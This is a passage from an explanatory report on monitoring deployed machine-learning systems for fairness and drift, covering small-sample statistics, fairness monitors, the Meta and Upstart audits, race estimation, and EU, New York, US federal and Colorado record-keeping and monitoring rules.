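$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times 0.38}{400}+\frac{0.55\times 0.45}{60}}\approx 0.069$$

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 13.5 points, so the true gap could plausibly be 20 points, or group B could be slightly ahead. With ten times the data, the margin would be about 4.3 points, and the same observed gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

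Nearly all the uncertainty comes from group B. If group A had ten times as many applicants and group B still had 60, the margin would fall only to 12.7 points. A large company can therefore have very imprecise fairness figures for its smallest groups.

A fixed threshold does not account for chance variation. That week's rates of 62% and 55% give a ratio of 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule. But if those were the true long-run rates, chance alone would push the weekly ratio below 0.8 about one week in five.

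The lender can get a more reliable answer by waiting ten weeks, but by then another 600 people from group B will have applied. A standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 19 points with one week of data, or about 6 points with ten weeks. Running both weekly and ten-week tests makes sense because a software fault that rejects most of group B needs a quick response, while a small, persistent gap takes a longer record to detect. Ferrara's size-adaptive tests use an ordinary large-sample test for big groups and Bayesian inference for small ones.

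Approval rates are even less certain for intersecting groups, such as older women in group B. If the 60 applicants split evenly by sex and into two age bands, each combination has 15 people, and the margin for its approval rate is about 25 points. But the lender can't ignore combinations, because differences between them can cancel out in the overall rates. If it approved 70% of men in group A and of women in group B, but 50% of women in group A and of men in group B, with equal numbers in each combination, the approval rate would be 60% for both sexes and for both groups.

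Many tools report the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups, which a very small group can determine. For one of Narla's models, which predicted reoffending, the largest gap in error rates between racial groups was 1.0, the highest possible value. The test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced the gap to 0.30. A minimum group size prevents this distortion, but then nobody checks how the model treats the smallest groups.

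*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) shows how much of an apparent effect can be noise. Tomar applied several methods for reducing unfairness to models trained on US census data. When a method narrowed a gap between races or between sexes by at least one point, at least one measure for combinations of race and sex got worse in 70% of cases. But unmodified models showed the same pattern in 55% of cases when Tomar reran them with different random settings and samples.

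### Two fairness monitors

Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, whose monitoring service is now closed to new customers, tests each period separately. AWS's *Bias drift for models in production* describes the steps:

1. The customer chooses a metric and an allowed range, for example a demographic parity difference between −0.1 and 0.1.
2. At regular intervals, say every two days, the software computes the metric from the decisions made since the last check.
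3. It builds a confidence interval around the result by bootstrapping, the resampling method described earlier.
4. It raises an alert only if the whole interval lies outside the allowed range.

The lender's weekly interval, from −6.5 to 20.5 points, overlaps the allowed range, so there would be no alert. With a margin of 13.5 points, the measured gap would have to exceed 23.5 points to trigger one. With two days of data, the margin is about 25 points and the gap would have to exceed 35. An overlap shows only that the data don't rule out a value within the allowed range, and data from small groups rule out very little. AWS is therefore too generous in interpreting an overlap as a sign that the metric is probably within that range.

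Narla's monitor is a cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds up small excesses over time. It treats a gap of up to 0.1 as acceptable and allows a further 0.01 of slack. If $d_t$ is the demographic parity difference in period $t$, the usual form of such a score is

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+d_t-0.11)$$

The alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds 0.1. If the gap is 0.14 in every period, the score rises to 0.03, 0.06, 0.09 and then 0.12, so the alarm goes off in the fourth period. A gap of 0.25 would set it off in the first period, and a constant gap of 0.10 would never set it off.

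With the lender's weekly numbers and a true gap of 14 points, this monitor would typically take about four weeks to raise an alarm. Clarify's rule would raise an alert in only about one week in twelve. But the CUSUM makes no allowance for group size. If the true gap were 7 points, which is within the convention, chance would still set it off roughly twice a year. A lender could use a higher alarm level for small groups, but detection would be slower.

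Narla tested the monitor on 21 combinations of model and data set, from criminal justice to education. In each simulation, software adjusted the model's thresholds to equalise the groups' rates, and then the gap between them gradually moved 60% of the way back to its original size.

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Alarm within two steps of deployment | 9 |
| Alarm seven or eight steps into the shift | 5 |
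| No alarm | 7 |

In the first group, the adjustment had never brought the gap below 0.1. A monitor is useful here because someone who compared only "before" and "after" would have thought some of these models had improved. But small groups distorted this result too. For one of the nine, an income model, the gap was only 0.08 among groups of at least 30 people, so a handful of records had triggered its alarm.

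The five alarms during the shift all came from models that used the same law school data, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. Six of the seven models without an alarm never had a gap above 0.1. The seventh, which predicted students' results, reached 0.13, but the simulation ended before the score had built up enough to trigger one. Narla presents the test as a proof of concept, since the drift was artificial and its size was fixed in advance.

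### Meta's housing ads

Repeated fairness measurements from two companies became public after outsiders accused the companies of discrimination or raised concerns about it. One is Meta, the owner of Facebook. In June 2022, the US government alleged that Meta's algorithms for choosing who sees housing ads relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta settled, paid a penalty of $115,054 and built the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

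Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. VRS counts an ad's impressions, meaning the times it appears on someone's screen, and calculates each group's share $d_g$. It compares this with $e_g$, the group's share of all ad impressions over the previous 30 days among people eligible to see the ad. The variance, which is not the usual statistical quantity of that name, is

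$$V=\frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g-d_g|$$

If women and men each account for 50% of the eligible impressions but the ad's impressions go 60% to women and 40% to men, the variance is 10%, meaning that a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the baseline. VRS then raises or lowers the ad's bids for particular users to reduce the variance.

The settlement set targets for the share of ads whose variance had to stay within 5% or 10%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for May to August 2024:

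| Variance | Target, ads with 300+ impressions | Result | Target, ads with over 1,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all eight targets. The two race results for ads with at least 300 impressions had improved from 81.3% and 58.8% in an earlier report by Guidehouse. About one ad in six still had a racial variance above 10%.

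Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but this is limited evidence that the underlying data were right. Meta proposed and pays Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent, and supplied the totals for each ad that Guidehouse used. Guidehouse had no individual records, so it built artificial data to test other parts of the process. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse can't independently verify how many people in each group saw an ad.

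They also object to the metric itself. Suppose an ad appears once to each of 1,000 men and ten times to each of 100 women. The impressions are balanced, but ten times as many men as women have seen the ad. The targets also give an ad with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million, so Meta could meet them while leaving some of its largest ads unbalanced. Meta could also reduce the variance by showing an ad to fewer people in the better-served group, without showing it to anyone new.

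Imana and colleagues tested the system by running pairs of identical ads, one with VRS and one without. VRS reduced the variance, but the ads using it reached fewer unique people and cost more per person reached. An alternative that splits an ad's budget reached more people in every group, at a lower cost than VRS. Guidehouse receives no cost data, so it could not have reported these cost differences.

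### Upstart's loan approvals

Upstart runs a platform that banks use to approve and price personal loans. Its model uses applicants' education as an input. Two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, worried that this could disadvantage people who attended historically Black colleges. In December 2020, Upstart and both groups agreed that the law firm Relman Colfax would test the model and publish its findings.

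Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) uses the selection-rate ratio, with a stricter threshold of 0.90 instead of 0.80. The disparity also had to be statistically significant, which helps to avoid false alarms in small groups. These were the ratios for final approvals:

| Applicants | First quarter of 2021 | First quarter of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Below 0.90 | Below 0.90 |
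| Female | Between 0.90 and 1 | Between 0.90 and 1 |
| Hispanic | Above 1 | Between 0.90 and 1 |

The ratio for Black applicants was also below 0.90 in the third quarter of 2021, so the disparity appeared in more than one period. Hispanic applicants went from an advantage to a disadvantage within a year. A single audit could not have detected this change, which may have been as small as from 1.01 to 0.99. Upstart itself supplied the 2022 results.

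For the first quarter of 2021, Relman Colfax assigned every applicant the same loan amount and term and applied one bank's limits. This isolates the model's effect, but the ratio describes what the model would have decided under those conditions, which may differ from actual loan approvals.

A ratio below 0.90 triggered a search for a model that would serve the same business purpose with a smaller disparity, but it did not prove that Upstart had broken the law. The monitors found a model that they thought would probably have worked. By then Upstart had updated its own model, so they recommended that it repeat the search with later versions.

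The monitors and Upstart never agreed on how accurate an alternative model had to be, which left open when Upstart must act on disparities. The monitors wanted to accept any model whose accuracy was within the current model's margin of error. Upstart wanted to test the difference between the two models directly, and argued that the monitors' approach would make its predictions unacceptably worse. In the final report, Relman Colfax (2024) warns that lenders may rarely adopt fairer models if these have to match the current model's accuracy exactly. Upstart did improve how it looks for disparities by adopting most of the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and better tests before each model update.

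### When group membership is unknown

Meta and Upstart had no records of people's race, and most US lenders outside the mortgage market have none either. Some people won't disclose their demographic information when asked. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, give the example of job applicants who withhold their gender because they fear discrimination in a field dominated by the other sex.

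Missing answers bias the results if approved and declined applicants answer at different rates. Suppose the lender approves 55% of group B and asks about group membership afterwards. If 80% of the approved applicants answer but only 50% of the declined ones do, the measured approval rate is 66%. Asking before the decision avoids this bias, though people who expect to be declined may still be less willing to answer.

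Meta and Upstart both estimated race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). BISG starts with the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname and adjusts it for where the applicant lives:

$$P(\text{race}\mid \text{surname, area})\propto P(\text{race}\mid \text{surname})\times P(\text{area}\mid \text{race})$$

If half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's area, the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 75%. In the Upstart tests, this person would count as three-quarters of a Black applicant and a quarter of a white one. Meta instead uses a 50% cutoff, and Guidehouse found that its results were sensitive to that choice.

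Random errors in these labels usually make a gap look smaller than it is. If the true approval rates are 62% for A and 50% for B, but a fifth of the people labelled B belong to A and a twentieth of those labelled A belong to B, the measured gap is 9 points instead of 12. Errors that aren't random can exaggerate the gap. For example, BISG may label Black applicants in mostly white areas as white, and if these applicants have above-average incomes, the measured approval rate for Black applicants will be too low. Relman Colfax did not test for disparities affecting Native American or multiracial applicants because the estimates for these groups were too unreliable.

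A lender can also avoid labelling individuals and calculate what its totals allow. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, combine a company's own records with public data, such as a census, that share a variable with them. In a simplified example, a bank knows its applicants' occupations, and the census gives the share of each occupation that belongs to group B:

| Occupation | Applicants | Approved | Expected in group B |
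|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Drivers | 100 | 30 | 60 |

The bank declined only 10 nurses, so it approved at least 10 of the 20 in group B. It approved between 0 and 30 of the group's 60 drivers. The approval rate for group B is therefore between 12.5% and 62.5%, and the rate for everyone else is between 58% and 92%. These bounds are compatible with both extreme discrimination and none. If the bank assumes that approval doesn't depend on group within an occupation, it gets point estimates of 45% and 70%, but this assumption rules out much of the discrimination the bank is trying to detect.

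In all 25,000 cases that Ramineni and colleagues simulated, the bounds contained the true value. The average of all the possible values was almost unbiased overall, but its error for the demographic parity difference had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, too large for a lender worried about a 7-point gap. Their method also handled only three yes-or-no variables, and the computation grows exponentially as variables are added. The result depends on the assumption that nurses who apply for loans resemble nurses in the census.

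A trusted third party can hold the group labels instead. The lender sends it coded decisions, and the third party matches them to the labels and returns only each group's approval rate. Matching introduces errors, for example when someone has changed their name, and people without a match may differ from the rest. To protect individuals, the third party may also withhold results for small groups or add random noise, which further reduces the reliability of the least certain figures.

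The privacy objection is that a list of people's race or religion could leak or help someone to discriminate. Estimating race also assigns a label to people who may have chosen not to give one. But a lender without this data can still discriminate through features such as postcode, and nobody could measure it. This is a convincing reason to use the labels if they stay separate from the lending system and only totals are released. It is weaker for very small groups, where even a total can reveal something about an individual.

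### Bias in chatbot conversations

A chatbot usually has no approval rate to compare across groups, and people in different groups ask it for different things. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), an OpenAI study, therefore compared ChatGPT's replies to real requests when only the user's name changed, for example from a typically male name to a typically female one. The study used a language model to judge whether the differences reflected a harmful stereotype, and covered six models and 66 kinds of task.

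OpenAI reported that fewer than 1% of the name-based differences reflected a harmful stereotype. The judge agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race, so the results on race are less certain. Changing only the name isolates its effect, but it can't show whether the chatbot gives worse answers to people who write in a particular dialect.

In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI used a language model to grade replies for faults such as presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own or covering only one side of an issue. From a sample of real traffic, it estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias. This is a percentage of all replies, including recipes and computer code. If 1% of replies concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of the political replies were biased.

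Such a low rate is also hard to measure, because a judge that wrongly flagged one neutral reply in 10,000 would produce the same rate even if no reply were biased. OpenAI could better monitor political bias over time by tracking the rate among political conversations.

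## What the law requires to be logged and monitored

Meta and Upstart measured fairness repeatedly because outsiders had accused or questioned them. Most companies are subject only to general rules, which more often require keeping records than examining them. A lender could satisfy a record-keeping rule by storing every application for years without ever reviewing them.

### What an EU log must contain

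Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so the lender's model would qualify if it operated in the EU.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks and major modifications, and events that the system's maker and users need for monitoring. For most systems, the article doesn't specify which fields to log. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging each prediction with information about it, and names drift detection as one use of the log. This is a sensible reading of the article, but a lender that stored its scores without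 the cutoff or the loan officer's override could also argue that it had complied.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place. Its log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Suppose police compare 10,000 faces with a watchlist and the software reports 12 matches. The minimum log would include those 12 faces and the names of the officers who checked them. This would help an auditor find false matches, but not wanted people the software missed, and it would not show whether the officers accepted each match. Storing all 10,000 faces would help an auditor find missed matches, but the police would then have photographs of passers-by.

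### Who keeps the logs and who examines them

Under the Act, a system's provider develops it or sells it under its own name, and its deployer uses it. A lender that builds and uses its own credit model is both. Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers.

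Six months is too short for the lender, which waits a year to learn whether a borrower has defaulted. If it deleted its logs after six months, it could not check its predictions against the outcomes. The reference to the system's purpose arguably requires the lender to keep the logs longer. Regulated financial institutions must also store the logs with the documents they keep under financial services law.

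Article 26 separately requires deployers to monitor the system's operation using the provider's instructions, so how much they check depends on how good those instructions are. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. A regulated bank fulfils the monitoring duty by following its existing internal governance rules, so the article may change little for banks. Deployers that control the input data must also ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. This is the closest thing in the article to a rule on data drift, but it prescribes no test.

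Providers have the strongest duty to examine data. Under Article 72, they must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on performance throughout a system's lifetime, to evaluate whether it still complies with the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*). A provider that only archived its logs would be in breach. The European Commission's *Recital 155* page says the aim is for providers to learn from experience and correct problems in time. But Article 72 sets no metric, frequency or alert threshold. A company that sells a credit model to 50 lenders may also depend on those lenders to tell it who defaulted.

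### Later start dates

The duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not yet apply as of 6 December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

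Article 72 is in a different chapter, which the amendments did not postpone, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the amendments did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and it is hard to see which systems Article 72 could cover until those rules apply. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. Its template for these plans will be voluntary, whereas the original Act provided for a binding one.

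Many existing systems may escape the duties for longer. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use on the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that launches a credit model in November 2027 and never redesigns it may never have to log or monitor it under the Act. This gives the lender a reason to avoid redesigning an ageing model. The amended text doesn't specify whether routine retraining on new data counts as a significant change.

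### Sensitive data for detecting bias

One of the 2026 amendments, the new Article 4a, already applies. The original Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive personal data, such as race, religion or health, to detect and correct bias. Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models.

The company may use the data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the purpose. It must restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The article expressly creates no obligation for deployers to look for bias, or for companies to look for it in AI that isn't high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training and test data for bias, but that duty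 is among those postponed.

These conditions suit a single investigation better than continuous monitoring. A lender that compared approval rates by ethnicity every month would need new labels each time and have to justify them as strictly necessary. The ban on access by other parties also makes it harder to give the labels to an outside auditor. The lender doesn't need this permission for sex and age, because EU data protection law doesn't treat either as a special category.

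### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, requires fairness figures for automated tools that substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

The summary must give the number of applicants and the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. It must also give each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, and the number of people whom the employer couldn't assign to a group. The auditor may exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data from the impact ratios.

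If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the impact ratio from the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a large disparity among the top scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 50, and 45 of these are men, it interviews 9% of the men and 1% of the women. The ratio for interviews is 0.11, but the auditor does not have to report it.

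Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with the law, though it may have broken other laws against discrimination.

Soon after enforcement began, researchers at Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 bias audits and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. A missing audit or notice doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may not have used such a tool. Employers also decide for themselves whether a tool influences decisions enough to be covered, and outsiders can't easily check that judgment.

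The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the department had found one, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. One company could account for several instances, so the share of companies at fault is unclear, but the figures suggest that the department's reviews missed a lot.

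The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An employer that publishes a poor audit is therefore easier to catch than one that publishes nothing. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations.

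### US banks and medical devices

American bank regulators describe monitoring in more detail than the EU does, but only as advice. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. It recommends checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. Banks are also advised to compare outputs with real outcomes, and to consider adjusting or redeveloping a model if its errors keep exceeding the bank's own thresholds. This advice also covers models that a bank buys, so a bank following it would check purchased credit scores against defaults.

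The guidance includes explanations only as an option. A bank may find "interpretability measures" more practical when the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, so unfairness to applicants is relevant mainly if it costs the bank money.

Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, but they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and agents. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three regulators, announced plans to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI and agents. It also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models, including an appendix on compliance issues.

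Makers of AI medical devices must normally report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if they happened again. A gradual loss of accuracy can go unreported, because a doctor who discovers one missed tumour has little reason to suspect that the model has changed. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers plan how to monitor performance after release, but FDA guidance isn't binding. These rules don't cover some software that advises doctors, because it isn't legally a device.

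### Less legal pressure to measure disparities

American lenders have had an incentive to measure fairness even without an explicit duty to do so. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a policy or model that disproportionately harms a protected group can be unlawful, even without intent to discriminate, unless the company can justify it. A large gap in approval rates could therefore lead to a legal case, so lenders had reason to find the gap before a regulator did.

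In 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact rules, the ABA Banking Journal reports. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, the main federal law against discrimination in lending no longer provides for disparate-impact liability. The bureau had already stopped using the doctrine in supervision and enforcement, and it now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026), which a gap in approval rates does not provide.

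Opponents have sued, but they did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue into January 2027. Lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. The Fair Housing Act mainly concerns home loans, so the imaginary lender would have to consider only state law for most of its personal loans.

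The change probably weakens lenders' incentive to measure, but it also reduces the risk for those that avoided calculating approval rates by race for fear of giving federal regulators evidence against them. According to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*, the rule is likely to affect the firms that lenders hire to test for violations, but there are no figures yet on whether lenders are testing less.

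Other parts of Regulation B still require lenders to keep consumers' applications, and the information used to evaluate them, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. Lenders must also give declined applicants the main reasons or tell them how to get those reasons. Lenders don't have to check how often each reason occurs or whom it affects to meet either requirement.

### Colorado's replacement law

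As of 6 December 2026, Colorado has no AI law of this kind in force. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems and to assess the systems' impact every year. The state repealed it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

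Colorado's new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but still requires companies to disclose their use of the software and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies must tell people when software will be used to make an important decision about them. After an unfavourable decision, they must explain it, provide information on request about the inputs used, and offer a human review, according to Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado’s Repeal and Replacement*. A declined applicant could use these rights to discover that the lender had her income wrong, but not that the model declines people like her too often, which the lender no longer has to assess every year.

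### The rules compared

In this table, "keep" means storing records, "examine" means analysing them, and a dash means that the rule has no specific requirement.

| Rule | Status on 6 December 2026 | Inputs | Outputs | Decisions | Explanations | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Keep relevant events; ensure data are suitable | Keep relevant events; examine performance | — | — | Examine training and test data for bias |
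| NYC Local Law 144 | In force | — | Examine yearly by group | Examine yearly by group, if the tool selects people | — | Publish impact ratios |
| US bank guidance | Current, not binding | Examine | Examine against outcomes | — | Optional | — |
| US medical device reporting | In force | — | Report serious harm and some malfunctions | — | — | — |
| US Regulation B | In force | Keep for 25 months | Keep if used to evaluate the application | Keep for 25 months | Give reasons for refusal | No duty to measure |
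| Colorado SB 26-189 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Disclose on request | — | Offer human review | Explain unfavourable decisions | — |

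## Why coverage stays narrow

The law lets most companies decide what to monitor, so the reasons for narrow monitoring lie largely with the companies themselves. In the 2022 survey, Zimelewicz and colleagues found that most respondents considered monitoring highly or extremely relevant, so indifference is probably not the main reason. Respondents described practical problems. Their teams had no established way to monitor models, had to build their own tools and found it hard to choose metrics. The largest group of respondents had only one or two years' experience with machine-learning projects, so inexperience may account for some of these problems.

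### The obstacles people report

For their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues counted how many sources reported each of 19 obstacles to monitoring, and how many offered a solution to at least part of it. These are some of the results:

| Obstacle | Sources reporting it | Sources addressing part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating the root cause of a problem | 31 | A few |
| Organisation and skills | 30 | 10 |
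| Choosing between trade-offs, such as coverage and cost | 19 | 9 |
| Unavailable ground truth | 15 | 8 |
| Alert quality and thresholds | 15 | 19 |
| Cost and computing overhead | 8 | 14 |
| Gaps in responsible AI, such as fairness | 4 | 17 |

About a third of all mentions of obstacles come from interviews, surveys and similar studies of practitioners. Another quarter come from the websites of monitoring tools, whose makers have a reason to write about problems they can solve.

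Only four sources reported gaps in responsible AI, which Naveed and colleagues suggest may reflect narrow monitoring rather than maturity. A lender that never compares approval rates to check for fairness gets no false alarms about them, never struggles to trace a disparity to its cause, and so has no such problems to report to an interviewer. People who report difficulty isolating root causes, by contrast, must already have noticed a problem. The counts are therefore a better guide to the difficulties of running monitors than to why other monitors don't exist.

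### Missing outcomes and group data

Teams can't check predictions against outcomes when they don't have the outcomes. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups held to find out what teams record in practice. The 37 participants came from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. They talked through real incidents, including how each was discovered and how they found the cause.

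Teams tracked their models' predictions in six of the seven sessions, but the resulting actions in only four. They tracked business outcomes, such as sales or prevented losses, in four as well. Participants in four sessions described obstacles to collecting more outcomes. Some got feedback too late, and one team's product gave customers no way to provide it. Others couldn't leave a control group untreated because of regulation or the risk of losses.

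These barriers help explain why teams track outcomes less than predictions, but they don't explain well why so few teams monitor interpretability. Computing a feature attribution requires neither an outcome nor a group label, yet only 28% of respondents in 2022 monitored interpretability. Comparing approval rates between groups doesn't require outcomes either. Lenders often lack data on race, but they usually know their applicants' ages, so missing data can't explain a failure to compare age groups.

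Teams in four of the focus groups already tracked metrics separately for segments such as countries, device types, or new and established customers, so splitting data into groups was also familiar to them. But Leest and colleagues' catalogue of what teams systematically recorded contains no fairness metrics or feature attributions. Some teams may have measured fairness without mentioning it, because the discussions centred on incidents and an unfair pattern of decisions may never cause one.

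Missing data is an obstacle for people who do try to monitor fairness. One respondent to the 2025 survey by Naveed and colleagues said it was hard to ensure fairness across subgroups because the team lacked balanced ground truth for all of them.

### Cost and attention

The same survey included an open question about the challenges of monitoring. Of the responses, 40% concerned overhead, 31% set-up and configuration, 21% connecting monitoring tools to existing systems, and 8% the quality and availability of data. Only about 31 people answered, so the gap between overhead and set-up may be about three answers. The question was only for people who monitored their systems, so the results exclude anyone who had found monitoring too expensive to start.

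"Overhead" included computing, storage, labelling and the time people spent learning tools and dealing with false alarms. The 2026 review lists alert quality and manual work as separate obstacles, which may be why only eight of its sources mention cost. Storage is cheap for a small predictive model. If the lender keeps 10 kilobytes for each of its 10,000 monthly applications, it needs about 100 megabytes a month. Checking text costs more. An LLM judge that reads 10,000 tokens for each of the online shop's 100,000 monthly conversations would cost $2,000 a month at $2 per million tokens.

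People's time is often scarcer. Suppose the lender tests 20 features in each of ten customer segments every week, at the 5% level. Even if nothing has changed, it can expect ten false alarms a week. If each takes an hour to investigate, together they take a quarter of someone's working week. Real problems take longer, and about 40% of respondents to the 2025 survey needed at least three days to identify and fix one.

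One focus-group team reduced false alarms by reacting only when several signals changed together, such as the share of missing values in a feature and the distribution of predictions. But a team using this rule will miss any fault that affects only one signal.

The resources required are a good explanation for why teams limit the number of monitors and why few compute explanations for every prediction. They are a less convincing explanation for gaps in fairness monitoring. Once the lender has group labels, it can compare approval rates with one short database query a month, which is far less work than testing 200 distributions a week. Obtaining the labels and legal approval to use them may take much more work than the query.

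### Nobody owns the whole path

In the focus groups, different teams were often responsible for different stages between data and decision. Data engineers checked the source tables, machine-learning teams watched features and predictions, and business staff configured the rules that turned scores into actions. One participant estimated that their organisation had about a hundred times as many decision rules as models.

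Participants in four sessions reported monitoring gaps where one team's part of the system met another's. In five sessions, teams had no systematic overview of how data flowed through the system. One team spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives to a changed data ingestion setting. Another discovered after a few months that a filter had been excluding a quarter of its data. A team with a map of its data flows could quickly see which filter had reduced its sample.

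Teams also disagreed about what counted as a correct result. Data scientists checked whether predictions matched how often an outcome actually occurred, while business staff might want a steady number of actions. An alert that one group considers serious may look like normal operation to the other.

Divided ownership can hide unfair decisions even when every team does its own job well. Suppose the lender's model gives 60% of applicants in both group A and group B a score good enough for a loan. A separate rule, which the sales department manages, declines anyone who has lived at their address for less than a year. If this applies to 10% of group A and 30% of group B, regardless of score, the final approval rates are

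$$0.60\times 0.90=54\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.60\times 0.70=42\%$$

The ratio is 0.78, below the four-fifths threshold. The data team sees valid addresses, the modelling team sees equal scores, and the sales department sees its rule working as intended. Nobody will notice the gap unless someone is responsible for comparing the final decisions.

Responsibility was also unclear to the experts whom Rao and colleagues consulted for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In April and May 2025, they held three workshops with 33 federal employees, 26 outside experts and 157 people from NIST's AI Consortium, and reviewed 87 papers. (Their report gives total attendance as over 250, but these figures add up to 216.) Participants asked who should monitor models, who should fix the problems found and who has the power to act.

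Rao and colleagues found five groups of obstacles that affected every kind of monitoring: a lack of trusted methods and standards, poor visibility into AI systems, the pace of change, weak incentives, and shortages of money and qualified staff. These findings are expert opinion focused on generative AI, and don't show how much each obstacle narrows coverage.

The evidence for divided ownership is stronger, because the focus groups described specific faults that went unnoticed or took weeks to trace. Divided ownership accounts particularly well for the weak links between inputs, predictions and decisions. It doesn't account for why a modelling team that controls its own model records no explanations.

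### What tools and checklists include

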